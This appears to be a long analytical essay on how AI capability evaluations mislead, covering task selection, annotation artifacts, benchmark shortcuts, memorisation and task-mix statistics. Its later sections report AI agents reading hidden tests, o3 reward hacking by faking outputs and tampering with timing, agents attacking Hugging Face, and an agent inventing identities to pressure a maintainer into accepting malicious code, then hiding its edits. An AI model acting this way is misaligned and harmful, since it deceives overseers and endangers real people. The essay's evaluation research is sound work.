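When METR builds tasks beyond current models, it mostly chooses ones that models may manage within one to two years. This filter is milder than the one in Humanity's Last Exam, because METR predicts what future models can do instead of discarding everything that a particular model passes. METR's suite also includes very short, easy tasks, which it needs to estimate time horizons for older models. But the longer tasks matter most for the latest models, and those tasks are the ones METR is most likely to have chosen for their difficulty.

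The choice could bias METR's results in either direction. Tasks beyond current models may make those models look less capable than a representative sample of work would, which could be falsely reassuring. But METR also tries to avoid tasks that models still won't be able to do in two years. If it predicts this well, scores on its suite will rise faster than scores on work in general, which could cause a false alarm about the rate of progress. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

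METR's choice of skills could matter even more. When it applied its method to other kinds of work, time horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. An evaluator who kept only the tasks that models failed would collect many of that kind. An agent might then appear nearly helpless even if it could break into a server using only text commands.

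Terminal-Bench 3 instead filters tasks by how hard they are for people. According to Bercovich, it generally excludes tasks that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, such as writing a simple compiler or operating system. This rule doesn't target any particular model's weaknesses, so it avoids some of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found.

However, tasks that are hard for people often aren't hard for models. An agent can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But it may get stuck in an interactive program that a person would find simple. Bercovich therefore calls testing on models the best available way to diagnose difficulty, and suspects that a task falls short if its author can't show capable models failing it in interesting ways. This gives task authors a reason to look for whatever current models fail, even though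 the formal rule is about difficulty for people.

In agent tasks, missing information or a broken test has the same effect as a wrong answer key. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes task writers who start with working instructions and delete parts until the agent fails. The agent fails because it cannot guess what the writer wanted, not because the work is difficult. Fixing a bug sometimes turns a very hard task into a very easy one. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the unfixed task would falsely suggest that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

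Reviewers can detect many of these tasks by reading records of failed runs. Bercovich recommends comparing the part the task's author expected to be difficult with the part where agents fail. If several agents reach the same wrong answer, the instructions or the test may be at fault. Reviewers can also temporarily add detailed hints. If an agent still can't pass, they should look more closely at the test. If one short fact makes the task easy, the task mainly tested whether the agent knew that fact.

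Bercovich also suggests running agents in batches of five, which reduces the effect of luck. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time will fail five independent runs in a row only about 3% of the time. An evaluator who kept tasks after one failure would fill the suite with tasks the agent can often do.

### Dangerous actions that are easy

Terminal-Bench 3 reasonably leaves out easy tasks because it aims to measure progress at difficult work. The same rule would be a mistake in a dangerous capability evaluation, because many harmful actions are easy and become serious only when someone repeats them many times. A person can write a message that pretends to come from a bank in a few minutes. If one recipient in a thousand sends money, an agent that writes to 100,000 people will have about 100 victims. Trying common passwords on thousands of poorly protected devices is just as simple.

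A suite of hard tasks also reveals little about reliability. Suppose an agent has to repeat a simple step 1,000 times without a mistake, for example to keep many stolen accounts active. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each step will almost certainly fail at least once, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. Both would pass an ordinary test of the step nearly every time, so an evaluator might drop the test as too easy without noticing the difference.

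Measuring such high reliability is expensive. One of METR's researchers estimated that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. For a specific threat, an evaluator could instead run one easy task thousands of times in a simulation. This would be much cheaper than buying hundreds of new tasks, but the evaluator would learn less about how the agent handles unfamiliar situations.

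If every current model can perform an action, evaluators can reasonably assume, without testing, that a new model can perform it once too. But the harm also depends on how much each attempt costs, how many copies of the agent can work at the same time, and how long they can continue before a bank or network administrator stops them. A new model could be much more dangerous on all three counts and still get the same perfect score. Evaluators could keep such tasks and change what they measure, for example by recording how many simulated accounts an agent takes over per dollar before the defences block it.

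## Tasks that can be passed without the capability they test

A task that most models fail can still contain a shortcut that lets a model pass without the capability the author wanted to test. Researchers have studied these shortcuts most closely in language datasets, where a model can sometimes find the right answer from only half of the question.

### Guessing from the way people write

SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, began with photo captions. Crowdworkers read each caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

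Labelling a sentence in SNLI should require seeing the caption it was written about. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple classifier on only the sentences that workers had written. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test sentences correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

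The classifier was using annotation artifacts left by the workers' habits. Workers who needed a false sentence often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was asleep, which contradicts almost any photo of an activity. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for sentences that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective. Length was also a clue, since about half of the sentences with 12 or more words were of the "might be true" type. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, because the example about dogs contained several of them.

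To find the most revealing words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

For example, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that in part of SNLI, 84% of the sentences containing "sleeping" were false. About a third of all sentences were false, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.84/0.33, or about 2.5, and the PMI is 1.3 with base-2 logarithms. An unrelated word and label would have a PMI of zero. PMI can exaggerate the importance of rare words, since a word that occurs only once, in a false sentence, has a PMI of 1.6. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which reduces such a word's PMI to almost zero.

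Models that read both sentences also seem to have used these clues. The best of three leading models scored 93% on the SNLI items that the classifier had got right without the caption, and 73% on the others. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that earlier results had overstated models' ability. But the 73% may understate that ability, because the clues in those items often suggested the wrong answer. To get most of them right, the model must have used more than the clues.

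### Why more data does not remove the clues

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argued that no single word in a test of language understanding should by itself reveal anything about the answer. It called problems that meet this condition competency problems. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the writer could be sarcastic or could have written "not amazing". A model that only spots the word will often answer correctly without understanding the review, so the test partly measures something other than language understanding.

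To model how people break this condition, they imagined an author who draws items from an unbiased source, where positive and negative labels are equally common. Whenever a certain word appears with the negative label, the author rejects the item with probability r and draws again. The author keeps every positive item containing the word but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so the chance that a remaining item with the word is positive is:

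p(positive | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This gives 53% if r is 0.1 and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more items in the same way does not change these percentages but makes the bias easier to detect and learn. A rate of 53% looks like chance in 100 items containing the word, but begins to be distinguishable from chance in 1,500.

Gardner and colleagues built a statistical test on this model that accounts for how often each word occurs. In SNLI, it flagged many more words than an analysis based on PMI would, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". To see whether such words influence models, the researchers gave a trained model single words as input. The model gave each label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly linked to it than for the 50 most weakly linked. A single word is a very unnatural input, so the effect in full sentences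 may differ.

Recruiting more task writers reduces bias only if their habits differ. According to Gardner and colleagues, separate writers' biases can cancel out, but biases from shared instructions or a shared culture do not. Everyone who answers a bounty reads the same call for tasks, so a larger pool of contributors would not remove habits that the call creates.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubted that removing word clues could solve the problem. They gave the example of a four-item dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words and then longer phrases would eventually leave the model nothing to learn. They also thought that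 models should learn some associations, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objected to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separated words that accompany an answer from words that help determine it. In a film review, an actor's name would usually be the first kind and the word "not" the second. This distinction suggests that test authors, including those who write agent tasks, should ask whether a clue would still work outside the test.

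Replacing the crowdworkers with AI made the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4 and two other language models, then trained classifiers on only the sentences the models wrote. The classifiers labelled 86% to 96% of these sentences correctly, compared with 72% for sentences written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Newer models may write more varied sentences.

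### Tests that look for traces of the author's solution

Word patterns matter less in an autonomy suite because evaluators don't train agents on it. The task author's habits affect the results mainly through the scoring function. An author who already knows a solution tends to write a test that checks for the traces it leaves, such as a particular file or setting. An agent may then pass by producing those traces without doing the work, or fail because it did the work in a way that left different ones.

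Bercovich lists six common faults in tasks submitted to Terminal-Bench: instructions written by AI, instructions that dictate every step, difficulty that comes only from a complicated output format, solutions that depend on hidden knowledge, tests that check the wrong thing, and environments that agents can exploit.

Bercovich gives an invoice-cleaning task as one example of hidden knowledge. The task's author knows which misspellings are in the data and writes a solution that matches names by counting the letters that differ. Suppose this solution merges names that differ by up to two letters. An agent that merges only names one letter apart would fail, even though its rule might be just as sensible and the instructions wouldn't indicate which rule to use. Bercovich looks for this fault in the author's solution. A solution that gives the answer without investigating the problem may depend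 on information the agent doesn't have.

In another task, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests checked this by trying the operations. Others checked for specific permission settings, even though different settings might have the same effect. An agent could therefore protect the files correctly and still fail.

Bercovich's own task, installing Windows XP, shows how hard it can be to choose good traces to test for. The tests search the virtual disk for 12 Windows files, compare a screenshot with the login screen, and look for a picture that exists only if the setup scripts created the right user account. Each check makes it harder to pass without installing Windows, but also creates another way for a correct installation to fail.

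In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich says many tests are too narrow because their authors work backwards from their own solution. As a rough standard, two experts who read only the instructions should write tests that accept the same solutions.

### How many agent tasks have shortcuts

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them as intended. A language model classified the results of more than 40,000 runs, and in 395 tasks at least one agent appeared to have found such a shortcut. The researchers repeated the search on those tasks with more runs, checked some results by hand, and confirmed shortcuts in 331 tasks, or 18% of the total.

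| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks with a confirmed shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |

The rows add up to more than the totals because some tasks appear in more than one benchmark.

The table can't show which of the teams that built these benchmarks were more careful, because the benchmarks differ in more than who built them. The differences in their rates could also be luck. If all five had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 10% chance of a spread at least this wide, according to a chi-squared test that ignores the overlap.

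The most common shortcut, used in 62% of the 3,632 successful attacks, was a program that passed the tests but did no real work. In 29%, the agent made up the expected output. Agents also used loopholes in the task wording, read the tests or answers, or tampered with tools that the tests relied on. Some attacks fit several types. The shortcuts were specific to individual tasks, so maintainers can't remove them all with one change to the software that runs the benchmark.

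The agents had instructions to look for shortcuts, so the 18% measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents ordinarily cheat. It could be too low, since a stronger agent might find more shortcuts, or too high if the language model misclassified some genuine solutions as shortcuts. The agents also responded differently to the instructions. In the second round of attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

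### How often agents take a shortcut without being told to

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured ordinary behaviour by putting the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could open and recording whether it read them. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped completely when the instructions told it not to open files with solutions or tests. Gemini still opened the folder in 16.3% of runs when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it.

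Some of this behaviour was not clearly cheating. A note in the folder explained the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A passing score would still have been poor evidence of its skill, whether or not reading the tests counted as cheating.

If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way on ordinary tasks, and 18% of those tasks had shortcuts, it would use a shortcut in about 3% of runs with the general warning and 6% without it. Both figures are probably too high for most suites, because a real shortcut is usually harder to find than a folder of answers.

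The rate of reward hacking in METR's tests varied widely between sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench, which supplies the day-long machine learning tasks in METR's suite, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one task, o3 reward-hacked at some point in every run. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the entire scoring function, although the tasks were also harder and METR used different scaffolds. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timing.

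METR had tested its tasks on people and agents in advance, partly to prevent cheating, but these shortcuts remained. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of o3's plans fit the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding does not explain all of the behaviour.

When METR tested o3 on one task, asking it not to cheat did not solve the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods that the designer probably intended. METR did only 20 runs with each prompt, so the increase could be chance.

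METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a far more serious case. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible.

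In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks behind its first time horizon estimates and changed the definitions of another 40. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward hack, or the scoring function had an error, but it did not say how many tasks had each problem. Roth and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review. Both suites were already in use, and the changes affected about a third of the tasks in each.

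### Remembering the answer

A model can also pass a task by recalling a solution from its training data. HCAST tasks have four privacy levels, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Only METR has seen and used "fully private" tasks, as far as it knows. "Public problem" tasks are available online without their solutions, and "public solution" tasks are available with them. "Easy to memorize" tasks have public solutions that a model could remember particularly easily.

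Kwa, the time horizon paper's first author, replied to the contributor by posting a table of 91 of the tasks behind METR's first time horizon estimates. Thirty-two were fully private, 22 were public problems, 17 had public solutions, 18 were easy to memorize, and the other two were labeled "semi-private". Including the easily memorized tasks, 38% had public solutions, close to the 34% for HCAST as a whole.

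Witkin argued in Transformer that memorisation would have raised scores on some tasks but not others, making the results hard to interpret. A model has not necessarily memorised a solution just because it is public, but outside evaluators usually can't check what was in the training data.

Abstractapplic, the HCAST contributor, tried to measure the effect by repeating METR's analysis with only the fully private HCAST tasks. At first, this delayed the forecast for AI completing month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039. But one of the paper's authors pointed out that the analysis had also dropped 66 very short tasks, which METR had written itself and never published. Without them, the oldest models passed nothing, and the trend depended on about two years of data. When abstractapplic restored the short tasks, the forecast moved to mid-2030, a delay of about half a year. When the analysis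 included only models from GPT-4o onwards, the forecast was mid-2029, a delay of about two years.

Kwa replied that the original reanalysis had too little data to be useful. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (√(170/32)). Fitting the trend to a third of the original period makes its slope another three times as uncertain, so the error bars end up 6.9 times as wide. When Kwa used only the fully private HCAST tasks and recent models, the 80% confidence interval for when models would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. With the short tasks included, time horizons doubled roughly every eight months, close to the paper's estimate of seven.

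Memorisation therefore probably did not create METR's trend, but it could have made the trend steeper because, as abstractapplic noted, newer models have had more opportunities to train on the tasks. To test this, evaluators could change the details of each public task so that the published answer no longer works, then compare models' scores on the original and changed versions.

Whether a memorised answer causes a false alarm depends on the risk being tested. A model that remembers a published attack can still use it on unpatched computers, but remembering the solution to a research problem is poor evidence that a model could do new research.

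### Which way the score goes wrong

Shortcuts raise scores, which can cause false alarms. Ambiguous or broken tasks lower them, which can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model has the skill for a share c of the tasks. A share b of those are broken, so it fails them anyway, and it passes a share h of the remaining tasks through shortcuts. Its score is then:

score = c × (1 − b) + (1 − c) × h

Suppose models fail 15% of the tasks they have the skill for because those tasks are broken, and use shortcuts to pass 15% of the tasks they lack the skill for. A weak model with the skill for 10% of tasks would then score 22%, and a strong model with the skill for 90% would score 78%. Their scores would differ by only 56 percentage points, although the real difference is 80. Shortcuts distort the weak model's score more because it lacks the skill for more tasks, while broken tasks mainly lower the strong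 model's score.

A broken task can also lead an agent to look for a shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four models on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so a model that follows the instructions should fail. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks and often passed. On another test, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time, so a cheating rate from one set of tasks may not apply to another.

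METR excludes any successful cheating it detects from its reported results. Counting those runs as failures could understate a model's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the task would be more informative.

### What the defences catch

METR's bounty required a trial run of the task. A successful run shows that the task is possible, but trial runs are a poor way to find shortcuts because people rarely try them. METR knew of only one human baseliner who had reward hacked in the way models did, even though baseliners could earn more by scoring well. Bounty testers also had a reason to want the task accepted, because they shared the payment with the task's author.

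Bercovich says it was a mistake to assign reviewers at random for an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Those reviewers could tidy up a task but might not notice that its central idea was wrong. Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves. Bercovich also wants them to have written a task before, because experts in a subject often don't anticipate how agents might cheat.

Hiding the tests makes some shortcuts much harder. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software issues without seeing the tests, a setup METR considered much less likely to lead to reward hacking. But Terminal-Bench normally copies its tests into the environment only just before running them, and version 2.0 still had 14 tasks with confirmed shortcuts. An agent may be able to guess what a hidden test checks, so task authors should test a program on examples the agent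 has not seen, so that the program can't pass by producing one expected output.

Evaluators can search for shortcuts by attacking a task before accepting it. Bercovich has automated this for Terminal-Bench submissions by instructing an agent to cheat and letting reviewers examine what it tried. Even many attacks can miss a shortcut. *Terminal Wrench* used about 22 runs per task on average in its first stage. If an agent finds a particular shortcut in 5% of runs, 22 independent runs will miss it about a third of the time. Evaluators also need to repeat the attacks when stronger models appear. After fixing a shortcut, they should run the author's solution again, because Bercovich warns that a fix can make the task impossible. Models would then fail the task even if they had the capability it tests, which could falsely reassure evaluators.

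Evaluators can look for any remaining cheating in the records of the runs, but no method catches all of it. On runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared examining unusually high scores with asking another model to look for cheating. Both methods found the same two cases, the other model found two more, and examining high scores found one more.

Bercovich and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on a much larger set of runs. When it could read the agents' reasoning, it caught 82% of the runs that used shortcuts and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones. When it saw only the agents' actions and their results, it caught 44% with the same false positive rate. If 3% of an ordinary suite's runs used shortcuts, about two thirds of the runs it flagged would be legitimate, even if it could read the reasoning. People would have to review the flagged runs, and METR warns that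 recognising cheating can require close reading of the code and familiarity with the task.

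## What a score from a skewed suite says about danger

Even if reviewers removed every shortcut and broken task from a suite, its score would still depend on how many tasks it has of each kind. Most tasks in METR's suite involve software. How much evaluators can learn about other dangers from such a suite depends partly on how many of its tasks test for them.

### How the mix of tasks determines the score

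If every task counts equally, a suite's score is the sum, over all domains, of the domain's share of the tasks (w) times the model's success rate in it (s):

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here is an invented suite of 200 tasks, for an evaluator who cares equally about four domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Share of suite | Success rate | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 160 | 80% | 70% | 56 |
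| Hacking | 36 | 18% | 50% | 9 |
| Fraud | 4 | 2% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0% | unknown | 0 |

The model scores 65.5%, and would get the same score whether it was hopeless at persuasion or better than any con artist.

The evaluator can correct for the small share of fraud tasks by giving each domain a weight of 25%. Software, hacking and fraud together then add about 36 points. Persuasion could add anything from 0 to 25, so the reweighted score lies between about 36% and 61%. Reweighting can't narrow that range because the suite has no results for persuasion.

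Reweighting also makes the score noisier. The model passed one of the four fraud tasks. If it had failed that one through bad luck, the original score would have dropped by half a point, but the reweighted score by more than six. Adding 20 fraud tasks would therefore improve the evaluator's judgement much more than adding 20 software tasks.

An average may be the wrong summary. A model that always succeeds at persuasion and fails at everything else would average 25% across four equally weighted domains, but could still do a lot of harm. Evaluators looking for danger should pay most attention to the domain with the highest result, although the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

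### Why related tasks count for less

A model that passes one task in a family will often pass the others. Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a formula from survey sampling:

effective tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the average family size, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, every task provides separate information, and if it is 1, a whole family provides only as much information as one task. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, so m is about 2.9. If we assume ρ is 0.5, the suite provides as much information as about 119 independent tasks.

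That figure is too high if family sizes vary a lot, and METR's families range from 1 to 20 tasks. Suppose five families had 20 tasks each, 55 had two and 20 had one, which still makes 230 tasks in 80 families. The average task would belong to a family of nearly ten tasks, and the effective number would fall to 43. METR reduces the problem by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. In this example, that would raise the effective number to about 93.

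Clustering matters most when an evaluator wants reassurance from a handful of failures. Suppose a model fails all ten tasks for some danger. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate p at which ten failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%

If the ten tasks come from three families and ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises to about 58%. These figures are approximate because the clustering formula describes the variance of an average and is unreliable with so few families. But a model that can do half of all such tasks could plausibly fail all ten of these. Running each task several more times wouldn't help much, because the evaluator would only learn more about the same ten tasks.

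A few similar tasks have substantially changed one of METR's results. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the suite's 34 public tasks. METR traced almost all of that drop to RE-Bench, which has five tasks in the suite. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. The model would have looked much less capable on a suite with no such tasks, and more capable on one with 20.

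METR's confidence intervals take clustering into account. METR draws families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It recalculates the time horizon and repeats the process many times. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, and says the intervals already include it. The intervals do include the uncertainty from which software tasks the suite happens to contain, but not any error from a kind of task that nobody wrote, because METR can only draw families that are in the suite.

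### Estimating what nobody has submitted

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / items seen

Suppose a bounty receives 100 proposals, reviewers sort them into 30 kinds of threat, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next proposal is of a new kind is then about 12%. If every kind had already appeared many times, the next proposal would probably repeat one of them. An evaluator could use this estimate to decide when to stop. The bounty is worth keeping open at 12%, but at 1% it would be better to advertise somewhere else.

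The evaluator has to count proposals before filtering them. If reviewers reject duplicates first, almost every remaining kind will appear only once, and the estimate will be far too high. The estimate also depends on how finely the kinds are divided, since fraud could count as one kind or as ten.

The more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only what these contributors might send in response to this call. If the call discourages persuasion tasks, or no fraud investigator ever reads it, the estimate of what is missing could fall to zero while persuasion and fraud remain untested. METR and AISI could calculate this estimate from their own records, though neither seems to have published the counts it requires.

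### How much results vary with the kind of task

Missing kinds of task matter more because models do much better at some kinds of task than at others. The clearest evidence is METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In notes that METR published, one of the time horizon paper's main authors attributes the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. If the same ratio held for a model with a software horizon of 16 hours, its horizon for visual computer use would be 10 to 24 minutes. The same author puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

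Even within software, task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer test did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR's notes still have no explanation for this.

The original time horizon paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin quoted them in Transformer. A program can score every task. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require the agent to ration a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

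A bank fraud would differ from METR's tasks in most of these ways. Staff would react to the agent's actions, the agent would have a limited supply of stolen accounts, and one odd transfer could end the scheme. The bank might also change its checks halfway through. These differences mostly make real crimes harder than the tasks, so a high score on the suite could be a false alarm about fraud. But the suite also leaves out persuasion, so it could understate the danger from a model that is better at persuasion than at programming.

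To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers rated every task longer than a minute on 16 signs of "messiness". On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result. The result covers only models from early 2025 and before, so it doesn't show what current models can do. If the messier tasks were also longer, length would explain part of the low scores too. But the result shows how much scores on a suite can depend on how tidy its designers make the tasks.

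In a small suite, a task's subject can also be correlated with its length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' time horizons during 2025. Only six took between two and four hours, and most of those came from "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six longer ones. METR's curve gave it a time horizon of 59 minutes.

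According to the essay, Anthropic probably avoided training the model on hacking because of the risk of misuse. If so, the apparent limit on how long a task the model could complete partly reflected its weakness at hacking. Six failures are also weak evidence. Even if the tasks were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate would be 39%.

A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves also produce an exponential trend, so the trend does not depend on METR's choice of formula. One of the paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the biggest problems with how people use time horizons. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5, but an overall success rate of 75% against GPT-5's 70%. That five-point difference is eight or nine tasks out of 170, so someone who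 contributed one large family of tasks could noticeably change a model's time horizon.

METR's November 2026 update partly addressed the lack of variety by adding tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported, and they did poorly at designing AI evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on tasks a program can check, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

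One possible reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue. The suites that are easiest to score automatically therefore tend to test the skills that are easiest to train.

The new tasks leave some gaps. Kinniment and colleagues chose evidence relevant to speeding up AI research, and judging an argument or designing an evaluation is a sensible test for that. But neither task would show whether a model could talk an employee into giving up a password.

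### An incident outside the score

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the investigation's findings. AISI had been running a cyber challenge on simulated networks, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

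In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

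The challenge tested whether an agent could solve a problem on a simulated network, not whether it could deceive a stranger. An agent that failed after spending hours impersonating people would have received the same score as one that failed without impersonating anyone. METR had discouraged persuasion tasks because they need a human participant, but in this case an agent found one itself.

One such incident is enough to show that a suite's coverage is incomplete. Mythos 5 would try to manipulate a real person in order to finish a task, and could plan and sustain the attempt, but the score reflected none of this. The incident is weaker evidence of how persuasive the model is, since the maintainer said no. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real.

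The incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which later agents found and used. Runs that influence each other are like tasks from one family, and provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct.

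AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. A less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for longer, so the lack of similar reports from earlier evaluations is only weak evidence that nothing similar happened in them. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations.

Evaluators can extend a suite's coverage with little extra work by reading the records of runs for dangerous behaviour that the scoring function ignores. This works only if the environment gives the agent a chance to misbehave. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access, and it clearly has to, but the records won't show whether agents can deceive if they have no one to deceive. To test this safely, AISI would need simulated people or consenting participants.

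### Do dangerous skills improve together?

A defender of software-heavy suites could reply that the gaps matter little because models improve at everything together. The same model writes code, plans a fraud and argues with a victim, so a rising software score would be a warning about all three. There is some support for this. A commenter on Witkin's article in Transformer wrote that some critics had expected the exponential trend to be confined to software, but that METR's study of other domains had probably proved them wrong.

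If all skills improve at the same rate, a software suite gives early warning about any skill that lags behind software. A 40-fold to 100-fold gap in time horizon between software and visual computer use is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If time horizons double every 131 days, visual computer use would reach a given level about two years after software. An evaluator who acted on the software score would act too soon, which is a fairly safe mistake.

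The warning would come too late for a skill that is ahead of software. Suppose models became dangerously persuasive when their software horizon was still ten minutes. Even if the two skills improved at the same rate from then on, an evaluator waiting for a software horizon of several hours would recognize the danger years too late. The reply therefore depends on which skill is ahead as well as on how closely the two are related. METR's suite can't settle this for persuasion because none of its tasks involves a conversation with a person, as METR acknowledges in its published notes.

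Skills can also look more closely related than they are. Newer models are better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together over several years. A better check would be to compare models released at about the same time and see whether the ones that lead in software also lead in persuasion or fraud.

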